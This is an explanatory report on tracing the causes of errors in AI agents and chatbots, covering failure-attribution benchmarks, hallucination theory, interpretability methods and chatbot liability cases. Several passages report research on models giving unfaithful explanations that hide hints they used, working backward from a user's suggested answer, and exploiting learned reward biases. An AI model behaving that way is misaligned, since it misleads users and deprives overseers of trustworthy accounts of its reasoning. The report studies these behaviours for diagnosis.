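Some of the difficulty comes from the benchmark itself, whose logs contain what the agents wrote but not everything they received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that developers using such logs couldn't reliably find the cause of at least 21% of the failures. They built another benchmark, TraceElephant, with 220 failures and complete traces. When they hid the agents' inputs and the description of the system, the step accuracy of one method fell from 30% to 17%. Storing full traces therefore gives an insurer's investigators a considerable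 advantage.

### Four kinds of method

The simplest method is to give a language model the whole trace and ask which step was decisive. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Defa* with three recent models, which named the right step in only 15% to 18% of the Who&When runs. The models came within three steps of it in 61% to 73% of runs, but that is easy to do in a run of nine steps.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues got much better results by prompting leading commercial models directly, apparently showing them one step at a time (*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, 2026). They conclude that larger models don't consistently do better, which holds among the seven small open models they tested. But none of those exceeded 11% on the long runs, where the five commercial models scored between 25% and 39%.

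DeFA, a system by Deng and colleagues, uses a more elaborate method that follows the dependencies between steps. A model records what each step took from earlier ones, such as a figure or an instruction. DeFA then marks suspicious steps, traces where their information came from and how later steps used it, and compares the candidates. In one run, agents had to count the films that appeared in both of two top-ten lists. One agent retrieved the right table at step 12, another left out *Demon Slayer* when it compared the lists at step 16, and the wrong count, five instead of six, appeared at step 19. DeFA compared the table with the second agent's output and correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error.

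Researchers can also train a program on failures whose decisive step is known. Jin and colleagues used 1,496 failed runs and 1,044 successful ones. An existing language model reads each run, and a much smaller program learns to rank the steps from the numbers the model computes. The model reading the run can be different from the one that made the mistake, so the method also works on agents built from closed commercial models.

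Because labels are hard to obtain, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues use a model's internal signals instead of training on labels. Most steps in a failed run are ordinary, so they score each step by how far it departs from the usual patterns inside the model. They then adjust the scores using the model's attention, which is roughly how much it draws on each earlier step when it reads a later one. If step 7 looks odd and depends heavily on step 3, the score of step 3 rises. They still needed labels for a fifth of the runs to choose the method's settings.

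The table compares step accuracy on Who&When. Where a paper gives separate results for short and long runs, the last column shows their average, weighted by the number of runs of each kind.

| Method | Short runs | Long runs | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice (Jin and colleagues) | 16% | 6% | 13% |
| Best method in 2025 (Zhang and colleagues) | – | – | 14% |
| Reading the whole trace at once (Deng and colleagues) | – | – | 15–18% |
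| Prompting commercial models (Zheng and colleagues) | 43–52% | 25–39% | 38–47% |
| Following dependencies (Deng and colleagues) | – | – | 49–53% |
| Training on labelled failures (Jin and colleagues) | 45% | 33% | 42% |
| Internal signals, no labels in training (Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues) | 48% | 34% | 43% |

The best methods of late 2026 are therefore right about half the time, more than three times as often as in 2025. The order of the lower rows is much less informative. Zheng and colleagues' percentages are consistent with a test on only 28 long runs, and a score of 10 out of 28 is compatible with a true accuracy from 21% to 54%. The papers also used different models and parts of the benchmark, and some tests give the method the correct final answer, which makes the task easier.

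Scores on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, show how much such details matter. It consists of successful runs with one error planted in each, so the step where each run went wrong is known. Having a model read the whole trace at once scored about 70% in Deng and colleagues' test, but between 21% and 33% in Jin and colleagues', which used other models and a different selection of runs. Jin and colleagues' own method reached 91% after training on other runs from the same benchmark. An insurer should expect a score closer to the 33% that the method got on long runs with natural failures, unless it has labelled many of its own failed runs.

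### When several steps could be the cause

All these scores assume that each failure has one right answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) disputes this. In the study, three experienced AI engineers independently read 289 failed runs and marked every step they thought had caused the failure. All three marked only 16% of the marked steps, two marked 28%, and just one marked the remaining 56%. One reason is that people disagree about how an agent should have approached the task. An engineer who thinks the agent should have searched the web first will see its attempt to write code as a mistake, while a colleague sees it as reasonable.

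Their benchmark, MP-Bench, therefore keeps all the engineers' answers. It ranks the steps by how many engineers marked them, then scores a method from 0 to 1 on how closely its ranking matches, with most weight on the top places. To get each model's ranking, In and colleagues ran the model three times and ranked the steps by how often it named them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest model overall, scored 0.44 on runs from a hand-built system and 0.79 on shorter runs from automatically assembled systems, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for a random ranking. Combining models from different families raised the score on runs from the hand-built system to as much as 0.50.

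Weak models and methods must explain much of the poor 2025 result, because step accuracy on Who&When has risen from 14% to about 50% with a single label per run. In and colleagues are therefore only partly right to attribute the earlier poor results to the benchmarks rather than the models. The engineers also received no guidance on what should count as a cause, which probably increased their disagreement. Chen and colleagues' experts worked from a common definition and agreed more closely. Their independent labels for the decisive step reached an agreement of 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

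People are more consistent when they share a definition, but someone has to choose it, and Chen and colleagues chose a different one from Zhang and colleagues. If a later agent has the job of catching a mistake, Chen and colleagues count the run as recoverable until that agent fails to catch it. In the insurer's run, they would name the checker at step 5 instead of the reader at step 3. Both answers are defensible, but they lead to different repairs. The insurer could improve how the reader looks up the excess or make the checker open the policy, and doing both would be sensible.

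### Correcting the suspected step

The decisive step is defined by what would have happened if someone had corrected it, but most methods only have a model predict this. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that investigators should make the correction and run the agent again, because someone reading a finished trace can't tell a cause from something that merely happened in the same run. The paper cites an earlier study of 14 types of failure, in which agents often neglected to verify results even in successful runs. The checker's negligence at step 5 is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that this step caused the failure.

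The insurer would restore the run to the point just after step 3, replace £250 with £500 in the reader's report, and let the other agents continue. As with the burst-pipe letter, it would compare repeated runs with and without the change. If the run usually fails without the correction and succeeds with it, the wrong excess was a cause. Changing the wording of the letter at step 6 would make no difference, so the insurer could rule that step out. But it can't use reruns to choose between the reader and the checker, because correcting either one makes the run succeed.

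In Chen and colleagues' tests, correcting and rerunning steps raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, which means the method found the right step in about seven more of the 220 failures. The small gain is not surprising, since the method reran only steps it had already flagged as possible errors, which can rule out a wrongly flagged step but can't find one that was missed.

The restored run may also differ from the original without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 runs partway through, in a test environment whose tools failed at random, and resumed five copies of each. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool failed. Once the researchers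 saved that too, every copy matched the original. The experiment shows that copies need to be checked against the original run as well as against one another. It doesn't show how much this matters for real agents, because it involved no language model and the final result never changed.

Correcting the reader's report would not undo actions that other agents had already taken. If the payer had sent the money, the later agents would be working with an account that still showed the wrong payment. So the insurer also has to restore the account records, in a test copy where no real money can move.

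### Using an answer that is right half the time

At this level of accuracy, the methods can help an investigator decide where to look first. Engineers in the study by In and colleagues needed about 31 minutes to go through a run from the hand-built system, so one person would need about 52 hours for 100 such failures. Checking a ranked list of five suspected steps is much quicker than reading the whole run, and the list is more likely than a single answer to include the right step. In one part of TraceElephant, Jin and colleagues' method put the right step among its top five in 78% of runs. Suppose the insurer's lists include the right step three quarters of the time and each list takes eight minutes to test. Testing 100 lists would take about 13 hours and reading the remaining 25 runs in full would take another 13, which is half the time needed to read all 100. If correcting each of the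 five steps doesn't save the run, the investigator knows that the list has failed.

The insurer shouldn't let a program rewrite an agent's instructions just because it named that agent as the one at fault. DeFA's agent accuracy on Who&When was 69% to 72%, so nearly a third of those changes would be made to the wrong agent. Adding up the answers from hundreds of failures doesn't necessarily help, because if a method tends to pick late steps, the payer will look like the worst agent however many runs the insurer counts. To detect this, the insurer can have people trace a random sample of the failures in full.

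These benchmarks contain only runs that were already known to have failed. The methods that rank steps will also pick out a step as most likely to be at fault in a successful run, so the insurer still needs its other checks to find out which runs went wrong. It also has to choose its definition of the decisive step before it looks at the results, because if one contractor built the reader and another built the checker, each will prefer the definition that places the error in the other's component.

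## What can be learned from inside the model

When an error persists after investigators have ruled out the configuration, the cause is probably in the model's weights. These are numbers set by training, so no programmer can point to a faulty line of code. Researchers have a general theory of such errors and methods for tracing a particular answer to the training text or to calculations inside the model, but only the developer can use most of these methods.

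### Why models fabricate

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known theory of hallucination. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. The team asked an open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

The theory treats two stages of training separately. In pretraining, a model learns from a huge body of text how probable any piece of text is. In post-training, the developer adjusts the model to give useful answers.

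For pretraining, Kalai and colleagues compare generating statements with a simpler task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Half of the statements in their imagined test are true ones from the training text, and half are random false ones. Any language model can take this test if a statement counts as "judged valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. They prove that

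error rate of generated text ≥ 2 × share misjudged in the test − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false ones) − δ

δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in the training text, and pretraining tends to make it small. The middle term is tiny for birthdays, because each person has 364 wrong dates. So if a model misjudges 10% of the test statements, at least about 20% of what it generates will be wrong.

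A model will often generate a false statement if it gives that statement a high probability. A well-calibrated model that gives many true statements a low probability must spread a matching share of its output over low-probability statements, most of which are false.

A model can't work out a birthday it has never seen, because no pattern connects a name with a date. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining, because the share of facts that appear only once indicates how many the text leaves out altogether. Spelling and grammar patterns recur constantly, so models seldom get them wrong. By the same logic, a model that hasn't received the insurer's policy is more likely to invent the amount of the excess than to misuse the word "excess".

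DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as two or three in ten trials, probably because models receive text as tokens such as "EEP" rather than as letters. A reasoning model from the same company spelled the word out and found the one D. Models can also repeat errors from their training text.

### How marking rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most tests of models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, which is more than abstaining scores. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

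They propose that each question state a confidence threshold, t, and that a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points. If p is the chance that the answer is right, the expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

Abstaining always scores 0, so a model gains by answering only when the expected score for an answer, shown in the table, is above zero. This happens only when its confidence p is greater than the threshold t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the 2025 preprint gives 2, which doesn't fit its own formula).

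| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

*Nature* published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in April 2026. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher for accuracy than GPT-5-mini because it answered almost everything. It got more than three quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstained more and made far fewer errors. Benchmarks have been slow to change. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (September 2026) examines four that still give no reward for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues suggest deducting points for wrong answers, in which case giving no reward for abstaining would do no harm.

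### Objections to the theory

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue in *Incentives or Ontology?* that better marking can't stop models from fabricating answers, because fabrication results from the design of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. In their view, a transformer continues text according to statistical patterns and fills in something plausible where those patterns are sparse. They argue that no reward can teach it when to abstain, because it has no representation of which facts it has learned. In their experiments, an external program prevented all false answers by checking claims against a structured set of facts and blocking any that failed.

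Those experiments support external checks, at least for facts that someone has recorded, but they don't rule out other methods. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), researchers rewarded models for answering "I don't know" when uncertain. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Ackermann and Emanuilov also criticize a simpler theory than the one Kalai and colleagues hold, because Kalai and colleagues' pretraining result predicts some errors however answers are scored. OpenAI writes in its summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations.

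*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) takes the middle position that some fabrication is unavoidable and that the way models are scored increases it. This seems the most plausible view, though the argument about scoring shows only that it encourages fabrication, not how much of a particular model's fabrication results from it. A developer can also reward a model for declining to answer during its own training, whatever the public benchmarks reward.

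The theory also defines truth narrowly. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in an earlier version, by Kalai and Vempala, a fact is anything that belongs to the kind of documents the model learns from. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it produced a true statement that wasn't in Wikipedia. The 2025 version separates valid statements from errors but assumes that the training text contains only valid ones. Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher because real training text contains mistakes.

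### Asking the model for its reasons

The theory explains why a kind of error exists, but an insurer usually wants to know why one particular answer was wrong. The easiest method is to ask the model, but it is also one of the least reliable. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined the internal calculations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. The model correctly added 36 and 59 to get 95, but when asked how, it described the method taught in schools, in which you add 6 and 9, carry the one and then add the tens. Internally, one set of calculations had put the sum at roughly 92 while another had worked out that the last digit was 5. The model had learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, separately from learning to do it.

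A model's explanation can also leave out what changed its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues planted hints in multiple-choice questions, for example by arranging the sample questions so that the right answer was always (A). The hints drew models towards the suggested answers, but the models' written reasoning rarely mentioned the hints and justified the answers on other grounds. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues, reports that in similar tests, newer models that reason at length before answering also often used a hint without mentioning it.

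Lindsey and colleagues examined a model's internal computation and observed it working backward from a user's answer. The problem required the model to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't do directly, and multiply it by 5. The user mentioned having worked out the answer as 4. The model divided 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's figure, the model's reasoning changed to match it. In a similar problem that needed the square root of 64, the model always calculated 8, whatever the user suggested.

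Written reasoning may therefore be more reliable when the model can do the steps it writes down. Researchers disagree about how informative it is. Von Arx, Deng and colleagues at METR, a group that tests AI models, argued in 2025 that it may be highly informative even if it is sometimes unfaithful. According to the overview of earlier work in *Lie to Me* (2026), a test of three reasoning models found them substantially more faithful than models that don't reason first, but it used only one type of hint and one set of questions. The overview also covers evidence that a model can appear faithful while omitting key factors, and that this varies sharply between model families. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) includes pairs of contradictory questions to which models sometimes gave the same answer with different arguments. Reasoning models did better but were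 not entirely faithful.

An explanation is still useful because it suggests what to test. If the model's explanation for a refusal is the clause on empty houses, the insurer can remove the clause and replay the case 20 times. If the refusals continue, the explanation was wrong or incomplete. The insurer can also test whether a hint changes the answers by adding "I suppose this isn't covered?" to the customer's message and comparing the results with those for the original message.

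### Tracing an answer to the training text

An investigator might next ask which training texts produced the error. The most direct test would be to train the model again without a suspected text and see whether the error disappears, but this is far too expensive to repeat for each suspect. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought to modern machine learning in 2017, estimate the result without retraining:

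influence of a text on an answer = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the text, and ∇L is how much the loss changes when each weight changes slightly. H is the curvature of the loss over all the training data, which determines how far the weights would move if the text counted for more in training. ∇f is how much f, usually the log-probability of the answer, changes when each weight changes slightly.

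The formula is easier to follow for a model with only one weight. Suppose the model predicts repair bills, and its weight is the average of 100 past bills, £3,000. An investigator wants to know how adding a £5,000 bill would change the prediction. If the loss is half the squared error, ∇L is 3,000 − 5,000 = −2,000, while H and ∇f are both 1. The formula then gives an influence of 2,000. Because the new bill counts for about one hundredth of the total, the estimated rise is £20. Recalculating the average with the new bill gives a rise of £19.80.

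For a large model, the difficult part is H. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) worked with models of up to 52 billion weights. At that size H would contain 52 billion × 52 billion numbers, or about 2.7 × 10²¹, so they used an approximation. They found that in larger models the influential texts had a more abstract connection to the output. One limitation was that influence fell almost to zero when a text had the key phrases in the opposite order from the output. A text stating that a company's founder was Jane Smith might therefore have little influence on an answer that mentions Jane Smith first and then the company.

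Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) later found, in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, that the method performed poorly in most of the settings they tested. They blamed errors in the approximation and uncertainty about whether training had settled, but their most serious objection is to the idea itself, because a text can change the weights considerably without a corresponding change in what the model does. This objection matters more to an investigator, who needs to find the particular texts behind one answer, than to Grosse and colleagues, who were studying general patterns.

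Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, dropped the causal question and built a very fast search for matching text. It works with OLMo, a family of models whose training data is public. For the largest of them, that means 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. The system works in five steps:

1. It finds the longest passages in the answer that also appear word for word in the training data.
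2. It keeps the most distinctive ones, which tend to be long and contain rare words.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage.
4. It merges passages that overlap and extracts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how relevant they are to the request and the answer.

The search is fast because the system has sorted every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it. It can find a phrase among 4.6 trillion entries in about 42 steps by repeatedly halving the list. In tests, tracing an answer of about 458 tokens took 4.5 seconds on average.

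Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the answer or as evidence that it is true. Suppose a model that hasn't seen the insurer's booklet writes that cover ends after a house has been empty for 30 days. The search might find that phrase in hundreds of documents from other insurers. Removing any one of them probably wouldn't change the answer, so none is the cause by itself. The text that most influenced the answer might also be worded differently, so an exact search would miss it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) shows how easily this happens in software. After researchers renamed the variables in code snippets, OLMoTrace did well on passages of 7 tokens, but on passages longer than 15 tokens it ranked the true source far lower than a rival method did.

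Fabrications are harder still to trace, because no document contains the invented fact. When Lindsey and colleagues asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous one he didn't write. A text search would presumably find the title in many documents and his name in many others, but it wouldn't show why the model put them together.

### Following the calculation

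Lindsey and colleagues looked for that explanation inside the model. They first trained a substitute for part of the network, made up of 30 million features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to something a person can recognise, such as Texas or a number ending in 5. They then traced which features activated which others as the answer was produced. Because the substitute doesn't behave exactly like the original, they tested their conclusions by strengthening or weakening the same features in the original model.

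Researchers asked a language model which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model didn't recognise the name and replied that it could find no record of him. When they used the same model without its usual chat format, so that it just continued the text, it answered pickleball. In the chat format, a group of "can't answer" features seems to be active by default. The name Michael Jordan activates features for familiar people and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, in one case chess.

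The false Karpathy citation had a similar cause. The model apparently treated a familiar name as a sign that it had the answer. Karpathy's name weakly activated the features for familiar people and known answers, although the model couldn't name one of his papers. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. For Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it declined without any intervention.

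This is evidence against Ackermann and Emanuilov's claim that a transformer has no internal signal of what it knows. But the signal is crude, because it partly tracks whether the name is familiar. Lindsey and colleagues don't claim to have found the whole mechanism. Activating the unknown-name features for Michael Jordan wasn't enough to make the model decline to answer, and many of their interventions had to be much stronger than the activity they found in the original answers.

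In another case, the researchers knew the cause beforehand, because their colleagues had trained a model to add chocolate to recipes even where it didn't belong. When asked for the best ingredient for a soup, the model answered chocolate. Lindsey and colleagues found a strong direct path from ordinary cooking features to that answer and a weaker one through features for the biases the model had learned to satisfy. When they suppressed the bias features, the model answered vegetables instead. The method correctly traced the strange answer to the model's training, but the researchers already knew what to look for.

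The examples above are successes. Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured only a small part of what the model was doing. It can't explain why the model attends to one part of its input and not another, so it didn't show why the model used the hint in the cosine problem. Because the method misses so much, a search that finds nothing suspicious is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. A trained researcher usually needs one or two hours to get the overall picture. If failed attempts take as long, studying 100 errors would take 100 to 200 hours and yield about 25 explanations, not counting the time for experiments to confirm them.

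Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from 2024, and other models may work differently. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) examines why models fabricate when they could abstain. But a mechanism that researchers find in one model is only a hypothesis about another until someone with access to the other model tests it there.

### What each method requires

| Method | What it requires | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
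| Asking for reasons | Paid access | Possible causes to test |
| Repeating and altering the request | Paid access and labelled cases | Which inputs change the answer, and how often |
| Matching text | All the training data and a searchable index | Which documents share its wording |
| Influence functions | Weights, training data and heavy computing | An estimate of which texts mattered |
| Following the calculation | Weights, a trained substitute and specialists | Part of the mechanism, in some cases |

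An organisation that runs an open model on its own computers has the weights but often not the training data. With a fully open model such as OLMo, it has both. A customer that pays for access to a closed model usually has neither, so it cannot use the last three methods.

Such a customer can begin by repeating the question. Fabricated answers often differ from one attempt to the next, as Kalai's three birthdays did, and research on measuring models' uncertainty, including *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, relies on this. If a model gives three different policy limits when asked the same question, the insurer shouldn't trust any of them. Agreement between answers is less informative, because a model that has learned a false figure may repeat it every time.

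Given the lesson about familiar names, the insurer can also ask the model for the same obscure details about a well-known company and a little-known one, including some details that don't exist. If the model declines to answer about the little-known company but invents answers about the well-known one, reviewers should look most carefully at specific claims about well-known names.

A customer can also change the incentives in the prompt. *I-CALM* (2026) does this without changing the model, using a prompt that states what right answers, wrong answers and abstentions are worth and asks for the model's confidence. The insurer could try this on questions whose answers it knows. If the prompt tells the model to answer only when it is more than 90% confident, no more than about 10% of its answers should be wrong. If 25% are wrong, the model isn't following the threshold, and the insurer can't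 rely on the instruction.

Even a plain instruction to abstain can help. In a test of 50 questions in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), it eliminated unsupported answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but both models also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. By the rule of three, finding no unsupported answers in 50 is compatible with a true rate as high as about 6%. If the insurer's system behaved the same way, clerks would have to write as many as 800 of its 8,000 monthly letters themselves.

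These tests don't show what happened inside the model, but they can give the developer something to investigate. A report with the exact request, the model version and the number of wrong answers in 200 runs lets the developer's engineers reproduce the error and study it with methods the customer can't use. Whether they do so, and whether the customer learns the result, may depend on the contract.

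## Who answers in law for an error

When an insurer's chatbot gives a wrong answer, the insurer, the contractor that built the chatbot and the developer of the model may all have contributed to the error. Lawyers consider separately what each of them owes the injured person, what each owes a regulator, and which of them can recover the cost from another. The insurer may have to pay the customer first, then spend a year trying to get the money back from its contractor. A regulator may fine a company even if nobody lost anything, and following every regulation does not always protect a company from having to pay damages.

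The cause of the error matters most when the companies argue among themselves over who pays. Two cases about chatbots suggest that the customer can often win without knowing what caused the error.

### The organisation whose chatbot it was

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known decision about a deployer. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt looked for a flight on Air Canada's website, where a chatbot said that travellers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

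Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal person. He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He added that customers should not have to check one part of a website against another.

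The claim was for negligent misrepresentation. A claimant must show that the company owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that the claimant reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care. But the airline gave no information about the chatbot, so he seems to have inferred carelessness mainly from the wrong answer. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms without producing them, and a company that produced its terms might do better.

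Rivers awarded CA$650.88 plus interest and fees. He should have awarded ten dollars more. The tickets cost $794.98 and $845.38, or $1,640.36 together, but the decision gives the total as $1,630.36. Moffatt had added the prices correctly, and a program that redid the sum would have caught the mistake.

The decision binds only the two parties. The tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia, and Business Law Today acknowledges that its ruling was not a court decision. In a message to other legal scholars, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the decision low-level and its analysis rather superficial, though he expected many similar cases.

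The Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, gave a much fuller analysis on 12 May 2026. Two doctors known in the media as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick run Aesthetify, a company that offers minimally invasive beauty treatments. In April 2025, when a user asked about their qualifications, the chatbot on the company's website called them specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. After further questions, it gave them two more specialist titles that do not exist. Neither doctor had completed any specialist training.

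A consumer association sent Aesthetify a formal warning. The company switched the chatbot off, then had it changed so that the system prompt required neutral answers about specialists and a filter blocked the German word for "specialist". Aesthetify admitted the error but refused to pay €260 for the warning or to sign a binding promise not to repeat the error, so the association sued.

Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that nobody could tell whether the question, the training data or missing safeguards had caused the answers. The company said an outside firm had built and configured the chatbot using only texts from the website, which contained no such claim. It also argued that users know chatbots make mistakes.

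The judges rejected all of this. They regarded the chatbot as a technical means the company used to communicate with patients. The company had decided to use it and could set its limits, as the quick repair showed. The outside firm's role made no difference, because under German unfair competition law a company is responsible for those it hires. The judges saw no evidence that users generally distrust chatbots, and thought many trust a computer's answer more than a person's.

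The judges added that the company would have lost even if it were liable only for failing to take reasonable precautions. It was obvious that people considering cosmetic treatment would ask about a doctor's qualifications, and a false answer was easy to prevent. This reasoning would be weaker for a less predictable error, since a company can't filter a word until it knows which one to block. They also left open whether a company is liable for a false statement that a user prompts with a leading question.

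The court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the claims, threatened a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, and awarded the association its €260 plus interest. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes this ruling and *Moffatt* as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like other website content. That seems right, but the paper's headline, that the court held doctors liable, could mislead, because the order was against the company and no patient had asked for damages. The association was enforcing consumer law on behalf of the public, as a regulator does in some other countries.

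Other German courts may follow the ruling but don't have to. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the ruling as not final in June 2026 and open to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

### The vendor as the employer's agent

Neither case decided whether the company that built the chatbot could also be liable. In the most important lawsuit against a vendor, Derek Mobley sued Workday, an American company that makes hiring software, rather than the employers that used it. Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software and got none of them. He applied for one at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later.

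US federal law forbids employers to discriminate, and defines "employer" to include an employer's agents. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) let a case against Workday continue, although the company argued that it was only a software vendor. Judge Rita Lin reasoned that rejecting candidates and choosing whom to interview are traditional tasks of an employer, and that a company that takes over such a task becomes the employer's agent, whether it uses people or a program. She relied partly on an older case in which an outside administrator had calculated pensions from tables that favoured men. The court in that case had considered what task the employer handed over, not how the administrator performed it.

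Lin also asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that rejects graduates of historically Black colleges and doesn't tell the employers who buy it. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that if the vendor weren't liable as an agent, apparently nobody would be.

At that stage a judge must assume that the claimant's account is true, so Lin has not found that Workday discriminated against anyone. According to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, she dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. The remaining claims mostly allege disparate impact, which means that a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage whatever anyone intended. For example, if software advances 30% of male applicants and 18% of female applicants, the women's rate is 0.6 times the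 men's. Under a rule of thumb that US agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 suggests a problem. The employer or its agent can still defend the practice by showing that the job requires it.

Lin went further under California law on 22 June 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Workday wanted its liability to depend on whether its customers were liable. Lin refused because a vendor that carries out regulated activities for an employer answers directly for its own conduct. She followed the California Supreme Court's *Raines v US Healthworks Medical Group* (2023), which concerned a company that ran medical screening for employers. Other judges don't have to follow Lin's orders, but *Raines* is binding on California's courts on questions of California law.

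The next dispute is over whether applicants can sue as a group. More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim, which Lin provisionally allowed as a group action in May 2025. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked her to certify wider classes for race, sex, age and disability. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, they argue that a court can decide once whether Workday's screening technology discriminates, because Workday used the same technology for all its customers.

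Workday opposed both groups on 10 November. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" in its filing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It says two different companies built the three disputed features and that each customer switches them on and configures them. Workday also claims nobody has proved the tools assessed most of the applications, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). A hearing on the wider classes is due in March 2027, and Lin had not ruled on the age group when Infobae reported the filings.

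Workday also argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination law gives job applicants no right to sue over disparate impact, as two federal appeals courts have held, according to HR Dive. That argument wouldn't help it with the race or disability claims.

If Workday defeats the group claims, applicants could still sue individually, but few are likely to. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* cites experts who think such lawsuits are rare partly because many applicants don't know that an employer used AI.

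### When the client wrote the specification or changed the product

Lin's 2024 order outlines a defence for vendors by distinguishing Workday's alleged role from that of software that applies an employer's criteria "in a rote way". If an employer requires a driving licence and the software rejects everyone without one, the vendor has a good argument that the employer made the decision. The argument is much weaker if the software learns from past hiring which applicants to rank low, because no one at the employer has written that rule. Workday's point that customers configure its features may therefore help it both against the groups now and against being treated as an agent later.

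In injury claims, American courts have long accepted a similar defence from manufacturers that follow a customer's design. The manufacturer is generally not liable unless the design was so obviously dangerous that a competent manufacturer would have refused to build it. A manufacturer can also defend itself by showing that someone substantially changed the product after the sale. A contractor could try both defences for a chatbot, for instance if the client insisted on an instruction to always give a definite answer, or later rewrote the system prompt. The contractor would need the written specification and a record of each version to prove this.

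### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

Under the EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), an injured person has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The directive replaces one from 1985, under which lawyers disputed whether software counted as a product.

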